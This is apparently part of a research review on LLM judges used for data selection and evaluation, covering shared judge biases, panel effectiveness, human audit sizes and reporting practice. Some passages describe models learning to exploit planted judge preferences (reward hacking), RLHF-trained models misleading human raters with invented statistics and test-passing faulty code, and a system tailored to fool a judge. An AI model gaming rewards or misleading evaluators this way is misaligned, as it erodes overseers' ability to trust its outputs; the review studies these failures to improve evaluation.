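| Late overclaim rate | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Across three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, the late Claude score rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The largest gains were 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. But almost every figure comes from a single run, and the 3-point medical gain is doubtful. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training, but a repeat with the same settings scored 23.1.

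Stopping at the best checkpoint would have helped more than dropout did. In science, the ordinary run's best checkpoint scored 67.5, ten points above the average score late in the run with dropout. But if a developer uses Claude to choose the stopping point, Claude becomes a selection judge, and the developer needs another judge to measure the result.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model's usual answers come to resemble the ones it writes with the rubric. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Because the signal relies on the rubric, it can't reveal criteria the rubric omits.

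### Which preferences a model learns

A judge has many preferences, and training doesn't exploit them all. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer contained particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one of these planted preferences at a time, on instruction-following prompts and on medical ones.

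The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. How soon it did so seemed to depend on whether the planted feature was already associated with good answers. The researchers measured that association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. The instruction-following runs gave these results.

| Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
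|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Praise for itself | 0.53 | 478 |

The medical runs followed roughly the same pattern. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. If a feature often appears in good answers, training that rewards those answers also makes the feature more common, and the model's answers then start to receive the bonus.

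The model never learned two of the preferences, blessings in instruction following and the planted format in medicine. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in its answers for it to discover the bonus. Difficulty also mattered. When asked directly, the model produced the planted format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and its exploitation of the format grew more slowly once it had begun.

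Data selection probably has a similar limit, since a judge can't select for a trait that no candidate has. The riskier traits are common ones that often accompany good answers, like the word "AI" in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues. These traits are also hard to catch with a held-out judge, because it will reward the good answers that contain them.

### Errors that judges share

A high score from a more capable held-out judge does not prove a real gain, because answers tuned to one judge can mislead others. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against judges that reason before scoring learned answer patterns that misled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

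Style is an obvious candidate for a preference that judges share. In a 2024 paper, Feuer and colleagues had four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, compare models on Arena-Hard prompts. Each judge gave an overall verdict and rated five separate qualities. Across models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

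In one experiment, changing an important fact in every one of a model's answers lowered its score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a little unfair because the rewrite changed the whole answer, while the factual error changed only one detail. Still, it shows that a judge can give answers most of their original score even when each contains a serious mistake.

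Those judges are now old, but later work found related problems. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how well judges' ratings of the same five qualities explained their overall verdicts on single comparisons. The ratings left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Ratings of different qualities were also strongly correlated, mostly above 0.93. If selection raises a judge's ratings for correctness, completeness and style together, the three gains may therefore reflect a single preference.

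Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran the broadest test of shared surface preferences in *Opening LLM Judges*, using 50 open judges from 21 model families on the part of LLMBar where the better-looking answer is the worse one. With both answer orders taken into account, the judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time on average, and 72% did worse than guessing. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time.

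If these judges had been unsure, their average would have been close to 50%. A score below that means many of them preferred the same wrong answers. The test was designed to provoke this, so it doesn't show how often it happens with ordinary answers. But data selection also favors answers that a judge likes, so it may collect unusually many wrong answers that judges prefer.

The judges' internal activations contained the information needed to do better. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on these activations, using human labels, and it agreed with people 84.6% of the time. It still reached 68.6% after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. Better ways of reading out a judge's assessment could therefore reduce some shared errors without a new model.

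Judges can also share gaps in knowledge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked 39 models' free-form answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The study separately measured how similar each model was to each judge, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. It used a variant of Cohen's kappa that counts the same wrong answer as agreement and different wrong answers as disagreement.

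Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. The remaining correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and the pattern also held for models outside the judge's own family. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A judge from another company can therefore favour a tuned model because both make the same mistakes.

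Safety scores have the same weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether surface features, such as an apology, change which answer judges consider safer. Panels of judges were much less sensitive to these features than single judges, but even the best panel reacted to apologies and answer order. If most judges consider an apologetic answer safer, filtering data for safety will keep more apologies, and a held-out safety judge will show a gain even if the model is no harder to misuse.

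### Does a panel help more than one strong judge?

How much a panel adds depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for judges in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)). On 300 pairs from a safety collection, average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

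Wrong labels in the test could explain part of this, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of pairs. Measured accuracy would be about 92%, and the judges' measured errors would have a correlation of 0.46 even though their actual mistakes are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation, but they used a panel of much weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

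In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used more reliable labels for three of the four tests below, with 100 people labelling each item. The nine judges, from seven model families, were worth about two independent votes on every test. On the items of one test where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguous labels can't be the whole explanation. Mixing families made little difference, as the average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families.

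| Test | Majority of nine judges (%) | Best single judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits better?) | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 92.7 | 95.5 |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel each time. Its score is slightly inflated because Kohli picked it using the correct answers, but luck can't explain a 6.5-point lead on 1,000 items. But a developer doesn't know in advance which judge is best. Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A panel protects against an unlucky choice, though agreement among its judges is weaker evidence than it seems. On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, while judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

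These tests measure accuracy on single items, but a developer needs to measure a gain. In the normal model from earlier, a held-out measure $H$ gives the winner an expected gain of

$$c_k\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2+\text{Cov}(B,B_H)}{\sigma_S},$$

where $B$ is the selection judge's bias and $B_H$ is the bias of the held-out measure. If $H$ is the average score of a panel, the covariance is just the average of its members' covariances. In the worked example, the true gain was 2.3 points and the second judge measured 2.9. Ten judges that each share as much bias with the selection judge would also measure 2.9 on average. A panel makes the estimate less noisy, but it reduces shared judge error only if some of its members share less bias with the selection judge.

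Weaker models can serve as held-out judges whose errors correlate less with those of a frontier selection judge. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones, compared with 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies. But weak judges also make real gains look smaller. Suppose the tuned model's answer is better on 60% of prompts. A judge that is right 92% of the time, whichever model is better, gives it a win rate of 58.4%. A judge that is right 66% of the time, the average for the small open judges on RewardBench, gives it 53.2%. A developer could mistake this difference for overfitting to the selection judge.

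Combining strong and weak judges in one vote gave mixed results. On the safety pairs, a panel of six frontier and five open judges was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. On RewardBench, the larger panel did slightly worse, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

For most checks, it is better to start with one strong judge from an unrelated family than with a panel. A second judge of similar strength adds little independent evidence, so asking the first judge to compare the same answers without the rubric is likely to reveal more. A developer who uses a panel should average its votes on each prompt before calculating an interval. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote from ten judges as independent, 28% of their 100-prompt comparisons in one category showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each prompt once.

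## What do human audits reveal, and how large must they be?

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, so a developer eventually has to ask people whether the selected system is better. Few studies of data selection have people evaluate both the selected system and the baseline. The best evidence comes from document retrieval and machine translation, where researchers use automatic scores to build systems and then pay people to check the results.

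### Document retrieval

NIST, the US standards institute, runs a yearly evaluation of search systems called TREC. In one part of the 2024 round, teams submitted a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries. The organisers graded passages with the tool from *UMBRELA* (2024), which prompts GPT-4o to rate how relevant a passage is to a query. Human assessors also graded passages for some of the queries. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared how the two sets of grades ranked 77 submissions and concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace manual ones.

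Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed. The LLM-based and human rankings of systems were similar overall, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, but that figure is raised by weak systems, which are easy to tell apart. Among the 20 systems that did best under human assessment, tau was only 0.51.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using the judge. They re-sorted each submission's passages by UMBRELA's grades, and the results improved under human assessment as well. One real submission had already been made similarly, by re-sorting the organisers' baseline list with another LLM prompt, and the list rose from 9th to 4th place in the human ranking.

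As a measure, however, UMBRELA became less reliable. The table gives its agreement with the human ranking, as Kendall's tau.

| Systems compared | As submitted | Re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. This gap does not measure the lost gain, because it leaves out the systems' scores before re-sorting. Upadhyay and colleagues had already found that the human assessors graded more strictly than UMBRELA.

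The evidence is weaker at the top. Among the five best re-sorted systems, tau was −0.40, meaning UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Two random orderings of five systems would disagree on at least seven pairs about a quarter of the time, and the assessors had graded only 27 queries. The result therefore suggests that UMBRELA could no longer rank the top systems, but not that it reversed their order.

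A related judge can cause the same problem. One team built a system to exploit automatic grading. The system pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade and compare them, using prompts other than UMBRELA's. It ranked 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment.

### Machine translation

Researchers score translations with automatic metrics, many of which are neural models trained on human ratings. A translation system can generate many candidates and keep the one that a metric scores highest. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) did this with 128 candidates per source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The baseline was the model's ordinary translation, produced by taking the most probable next word at each step.

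Choosing candidate translations with MetricX lowered the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. Scores also improved on metrics from another family, such as XCOMET-XXL, which rose from 82.3 to 85.5. A developer who had held out XCOMET-XXL as an independent check would have concluded that the translations had improved.

Human raters generally found translations chosen by a single metric no better than the ordinary ones. They marked the errors in translations of 400 text segments for each of six language pairs, and the same rater assessed every version of a segment. In four combinations of metric and language pair, including MetricX for Chinese to English, the chosen translations were significantly worse, so the surviving share of the gain was below zero.

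The types of error help explain why. For Chinese user reviews translated into English, choosing translations by MetricX reduced the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In one case, a seller had said that a parcel had not shipped yet, but both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL gave a better score to a smooth translation that wrongly said the item was out of stock.

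Human raters in earlier studies favoured translations chosen by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came mainly from better fluency and style, which newer models already have. Raters in their study even preferred Gemini's ordinary translations to the reference translations.

Choosing with several metrics worked better. The best system in the human evaluation picked the candidate with the best average rank across a varied group of metrics, and it significantly beat the ordinary translations. A candidate that exploits a fault in one metric is less likely to win when the ranking also includes metrics without that fault. But each translation had only one rater, so individual ratings may be unreliable.

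Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, ran an experiment closer to data selection. They trained Gemma-2B, a small model, on 80,000 translation examples chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by their score on one of three metrics. The table shows the gain over random selection for English to Chinese, which for MetricX is the fall in the error score.

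| Metric that chose the data | Gain on COMETKIWI | Gain on XCOMET | Gain on MetricX | Gain on BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKIWI | 5.20 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 4.46 |
| XCOMET | 0.75 | 5.28 | 0.63 | 2.46 |
| MetricX | 4.29 | 4.34 | 1.49 | 1.37 |

Each of the three metrics gave the highest score to the model trained on data that metric had selected. If a point on COMETKIWI about equals a point on XCOMET, 72% of COMETKIWI's gain survives under XCOMET, but only 14% of XCOMET's gain survives under COMETKIWI. The crossed design described earlier gives an estimate of 3.0 points for the judge-specific part, more than half the average reported gain. Still, every gain is positive, including those on the phrase-matching metric BLEU, which wasn't used for selection. Filtering probably helped, but nobody rated these models' translations by hand, so we can't tell which filter helped most.

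The problem has also affected public competitions. In the 2024 round of WMT, the annual machine translation evaluation, a system that chose its outputs with the metric COMET came first on all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human assessment. Pombal and colleagues found that two other metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, agreed with the human comparisons involving this system no better than COMET did, so switching to either would not have helped.

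In the next round, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic rankings might favour systems that choose outputs this way, and said that the human evaluation would replace those rankings.

### Why old agreement figures expire

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), turns the retrieval findings into a general argument:

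1. Researchers show that a judge ranks existing systems much as people do.
2. Developers then use the judge inside new systems, for example to re-sort documents or filter training data. This often brings real improvements.
3. The new systems increasingly produce what the judge rewards, so they no longer resemble the systems on which researchers tested it.
4. The old agreement figure stops describing the judge's accuracy, and a worse system can win.

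Dietz concludes that people must check the judge again in every round, using current systems. For data selection, this means measuring agreement on answers from the selected model rather than relying only on the figure in the benchmark's original paper, because selection tends to keep the candidates that the judge overrates. We can infer from this that agreement can fall, but not by how much. In the TREC simulation, agreement fell substantially across the top 60 systems and only slightly among the top 20.

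Dietz's further claim that developers cannot build human judgment into a system in the same way is only partly true. A developer can't ask people to score millions of candidates, and raters who see the outputs for the first time had no influence on the selection. But a developer can select with a model that imitates human ratings, such as a reward model or a neural translation metric.

The raters in the study by Kovacs and colleagues still caught the loss of accuracy because the metrics were imperfect imitations of human ratings. If a metric also reproduces the raters' weaknesses, selection will favour answers that exploit them, and human auditors may approve those answers too.

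### How many comparisons does an audit need?

Suppose people compare one answer from the selected system with one from the baseline on each prompt. If they truly prefer the selected system in a share $p$ of comparisons, the number needed to detect this is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

This gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

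| True preference for the selected system | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 200 |
| 65% | about 85 |

Detecting a preference half as far above 50% takes about four times as many comparisons. An audit of 160 questions, the size of the AlpaGasus human study, can reliably detect only a preference of about 61% or more. If a third of comparisons are ties, detecting a 55% preference takes about 1,170 comparisons instead of 780.

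Many gains from data selection are smaller than this. In the earlier worked example, the real gain was 2.3 points of win rate. If both systems win about half their comparisons against the reference answers, people would prefer the selected system about 52.3% of the time. Detecting that preference takes about 3,700 comparisons.

Estimating how much of the gain survives takes more human comparisons than showing that some gain exists. Suppose a judge prefers the selected system 60% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time in 780 comparisons. The gain over 50% is 10 points with the judge and 5 points with people, so the estimated surviving share is 0.5. But the human figure has a 95% interval of 51.5% to 58.5%, so the share could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, even if we treat the judge's figure as exact. Narrowing that range to between 0.4 and 0.6 would take about 9,500 comparisons.

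Adding prompts is usually better than adding raters, because people's votes on the same prompt tend to agree, as judges' votes do. If three people each judge the same 260 prompts and their votes have a correlation of 0.5, the 780 votes carry about as much information as 390 independent ones.

Careless raters make a real gain look smaller, as weak judges do. If raters identify the better answer 75% of the time, a true preference of 60% looks like 55%, and the audit needs four times as many comparisons to detect it.

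### Combining a judge with a few human labels

A method called prediction-powered inference uses a judge to reduce the number of human labels. It takes the judge's average over many prompts and corrects it with the average difference between people and the judge on a smaller set:

$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i}_{\text{judge only}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j)}_{\text{people and judge}}.$$

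$J$ is 1 if the judge prefers the selected system and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is the same for the person. In an invented example, the judge prefers the selected system on 60% of 2,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, people prefer it 55% of the time and the judge 61%. The correction is 55 − 61 = −6 points, so the estimated human preference rate is 54%.

The correction has its own sampling error. If people and the judge agree on 160 of the 200 prompts, the estimate has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. Giving the judge less weight by multiplying all its verdicts by 0.55, the best value here, gives an estimate of 54.4% with a standard error of 2.9 points, which is as precise as about 295 human labels without a judge.

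The 95% interval still runs from 49% to 60%, which includes 50%, so this audit can't show that people prefer the selected system. The judge's 2,000 verdicts alone would give a much narrower interval, 58% to 62%, but it estimates the judge's preference rate rather than people's.

The human labels must come from a random sample of the comparisons the developer wants to measure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting a judge's scores is riskier when comparing two models, because the judge may make different errors on each. If the judge overrates the selected system by 6 points and the baseline by 1, a correction estimated only from the baseline's answers leaves 5 points of false gain.

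### How many labels can a judge save?

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on these savings. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

They also showed that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The judge can then at best double the effective number of human labels, no matter how many extra prompts it scores.

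Agreement with human labels alone doesn't show how useful a judge is. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge rejects every wrong answer but also rejects correct answers that make up 10% of the total. The judge is right 90% of the time, and combining its verdicts with human labels makes each label as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed because it gives right and wrong answers the same verdict.

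The limit of two does not strictly apply to most comparisons between a selected system and its baseline, because the judge agrees with people more often than the selected system wins. For example, the judge might agree with people on 80% of comparisons while the system wins 55%. The formula with $\rho$ still holds. For two evenly matched systems, 80% agreement gives a correlation of 0.6 and a factor of about 1.6.

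Dorner and colleagues cite 85% agreement between GPT-4 and experts on MT-Bench, which would give a factor of just under 2. In their own MT-Bench analysis, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

Newer judges may do better, but disagreement between people limits how many human labels they can save. To make each human label as informative as four, a judge would have to agree with the raters about 93% of the time, while the annotators in the study by Awuni and colleagues agreed with each other only two thirds of the time.

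*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested prediction-powered inference on comparisons between translation systems. The amount of human annotation a metric saves depends on how well it predicts the difference between two systems' human scores on the same text, which can be much harder than predicting each score. With the LLM judge GEMBA, 95% confidence intervals based on the judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

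They also found that both systems should translate the same texts. Using different texts raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With few human labels, the standard significance test can too often report differences that don't exist. A permutation test was more reliable. It randomly swaps the two systems' results many times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

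### What people miss

A large audit can still give the wrong answer if the raters make consistent mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages or write short programs. Raters then had three minutes per reading question and ten per program to judge whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training.

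| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | Wrong outputs approved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of human ratings for this task | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved, so a human audit based on approval would have shown a gain that wasn't real. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments, selective quotations and invented statistics. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study, and the trained model often produced faulty programs that passed all of them. The raters spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the originals, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

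Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general argument that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

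The bugs they describe affect how the models learned to produce convincing wrong answers, but careful raters with limited time still approved many of those answers. The study is therefore better evidence of the limits of human audits than of how often training causes the problem. Like the rubric experiments, it used reinforcement learning, so it probably overstates the risk from data selection.

Style can mislead raters too. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. If an automated judge also scores these traits highly, selection will favour answers that have them, and a quick human comparison will seem to confirm the gain. Votes on sites such as LMArena carry this risk because anonymous users may spend only a minute on each.

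But a preference for length isn't always a mistake. In SummEval, a collection of summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to score higher. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.79 between length and human score, and finds that correcting for length made it harder to identify the best summaries. If people prefer a selected system's longer answers, a developer needs to check whether the extra text contains useful information before treating the preference as bias.

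Raters also disagree, and how much depends on the task. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.63. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. Many of those answers were probably easy to mark, so the close agreement is weak evidence that raters can compare two strong systems well. Raters can also agree because the same convincing mistake fooled them all.

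### When to use experts or reference answers

Ordinary users can judge whether an answer is clear, pleasant to read and relevant to their request. They are less suitable judges when they can't check its claims in the time available, as with medical advice, legal questions, long documents and most code. Expertise can change the result considerably. In translation, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that detailed expert ratings correlated poorly with the original WMT ratings and completely changed which automatic metrics looked best.

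How experts record their judgments also matters. If they only pick an overall winner, they can miss a loss of accuracy when the style is smoother. Asking them to mark individual errors reveals the loss, as it did in the translations chosen by MetricX.

For questions with a known answer, a reference check is cheaper than a human audit and harder to game. Wen and colleagues used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and these tests exposed faulty programs that had passed every test the raters wrote. For open-ended answers, a developer can have experts check the factual claims in a random sample from both systems and have ordinary users judge style and usefulness separately. If users prefer the selected system but experts find more errors in its answers, the developer should report both results, because an average would hide the loss of accuracy.

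## What should authors report?

Readers can't tell how much of a gain is real from the winning candidate's score alone. They also need to know how many candidates the authors compared, and which judge and prompts they used to choose between them. Existing guidance on LLM judges covers much of this, but little of it addresses using one judge for both selection and reporting.

### Existing guidance

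NIST released a first draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Evaluation institutes from nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in July. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators who tune prompts or settings to find out what a model can do. They should set aside 2 to 5 test items for exploration, use 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keep 20–30% for the final result. The three sets must not overlap, and evaluators shouldn't look at the final set during tuning. They should also record every setting they tried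 and check any LLM judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the number of items matters more. The percentages leave too few items in the final test to measure a small gain. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the final test would have 161 to 242 prompts, and a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 3.2 to 3.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the full set. Lumer and colleagues instead kept 91% of their tasks for the final test in their study of a research agent.

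The split prevents luck on the tuning items from inflating the final result. The judge's biases can still affect that result, because the same judge may score both sets. The Network suggests several judges or rubrics as an option, but it doesn't ask for a judge that wasn't used in tuning.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a more detailed checklist of 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. The questions cover the judge's version, the date of access, the full prompt, the cost and the evidence that the judge's scores are valid. The researchers warn that people often treat a judge as valid because an earlier study tested it, even if that study used a different task.

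One of the 45 questions is about whether the judge is used for data work, training or evaluation. An author who ticked two boxes would reveal an overlap, but no question covers whether the judge that selected the data also produced the published score.

Authors should also report which judge models and prompts they tried, because choosing which judge's results to report can be a form of selection too. Suppose two systems are equally good and three judges each measure the difference between them, with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points. An author who publishes only the most favourable of the three results will report a gain of 1.7 points on average.

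Dietz addresses the overlap directly, with four conditions for trusting a judge's scores. They draw partly on *Principles and Guidelines for the Use of LLM Judges* (2025), which Dietz wrote with eight colleagues:

- The judge is independent of the system it scores, with no shared model family, prompts or training signals.
- The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall score.
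- The evaluation relies on material from people, such as a list of facts that a good answer should contain, which a language model couldn't guess from the question.
- People check the judge again in every round, using current systems.

An evaluator can arrange the last three conditions. The first depends on how developers built their systems, so an evaluator can verify it only if the developers disclose which judges they used during development.

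For the repeated checks, Dietz recommends TREC Auto-Judge, which compares LLM judges with human assessments. A good result there applies only to the datasets, human assessments and kinds of system in that round. Authors who cite a judge's agreement with people should therefore give the date of the measurement and the systems it covered.

### How a held-out test wears out

Each time a developer changes something in response to a held-out score, the held-out test becomes part of the selection. This can inflate the score much more than picking the single best candidate does. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 200 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 54%. If the developer instead takes the majority answer to each question from the 100 or so sets that scored above 50%, the result will score about 60%, though it would still get only 50% on new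 questions. Each of those sets is slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote combines their small advantages.

Blum and Hardt described this attack in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine learning competitions. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the excess grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Their remedy is a leaderboard that changes only when a submission is clearly better than the best so far. With win rates and a step of 2 points, it works like this:

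1. The board starts at the baseline's win rate of 50%.
2. A candidate scores 51.4%. The improvement is less than 2 points, so the board still shows 50%.
3. Another scores 52.7%. The board rounds this to the nearest multiple of 2 and shows 52%.
4. A third scores 53.6%, which is less than 2 points above 52%, so the board doesn't change.

The board can rise at most 25 times between 50% and 100%, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden prompts. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

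$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

which grows much more slowly with the number of submissions. The drawback is that the board hides any gain smaller than its step, and many gains from data selection are only 2 or 3 points. Another version of the method sets the step from the standard error of the difference between two submissions, which helps when they do well on mostly the same prompts.

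*The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a method that answers a wider range of questions about the data. It needs a working set, which the developer may examine freely, and a hidden set:

1. The developer asks for a figure, such as a candidate's win rate.
2. A program calculates it on both sets.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the figure from the working set. The developer learns almost nothing about the hidden set.
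4. If they differ by more, the developer has probably overfitted to the working set. The program returns the hidden figure with some noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the developer needs a new hidden set.

Neither method protects against a judge's consistent preferences. If authors use a held-out judge to help choose among datasets, it becomes a second selection judge, even if a leaderboard carefully limits the feedback.

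Developers can also hold out whole benchmarks, as Lambert, Morrison and colleagues did for *Tülu 3* (2024), an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose data and training settings using one group of benchmarks and kept another group unseen until the end. For open-ended answers, the development benchmark was AlpacaEval, with its GPT-4 Turbo judge. The unseen benchmark, HREF, had different prompts and a different judge, a Llama model, along with reference answers written by people.

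Models that did well on IFEval, an instruction-following test the researchers had used during development, did far worse on an unseen version with other kinds of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) found that most models had overfitted to the small set of instruction types in such tests. Harder instructions could also explain some of the drop. The institute also held out a group of tests for its later OLMo 2 models.

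A held-out judge also loses its value if developers know what it will look for. In *Insider Knowledge* (2026), Dietz, Li and colleagues modified a system that answers questions by searching documents, so that it tailored its answers to the judge. The system reached near-perfect scores when it had or could predict parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of facts the judge checks.

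### A disclosure list

Eight entries would let a reader estimate most of the losses between a reported gain and a real one:

1. The exact version, date of access, settings and full prompt of every judge, and whether it selected, reported or only checked. Authors should also name the model that wrote the training answers, since a judge from its family may favour the result.
2. The number of datasets, prompts or settings the authors compared, including those they discarded, and the score of each.
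3. The number of prompts in the selection set and in the final test, and how the authors checked for overlap. Two differently worded questions about the same article overlap too.
4. How often the authors consulted the held-out measure before making their final choice.
5. The gain on the original prompts, on fresh prompts, under a held-out judge and with people, all on one scale and with intervals.
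6. The result of training on the same number of randomly chosen examples, and how many random draws it averages.
7. The number of prompts, raters and verdicts in the human audit, what the raters compared, and whether they knew which system was which.
8. Every answer from the baseline and the winner, with each judge's verdict on it.

Authors should also state which kind of accuracy an interval describes. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions it hasn't seen. A developer who wants to know whether a gain will carry over to new questions needs an interval for the second, which also accounts for chance in which questions the test includes.

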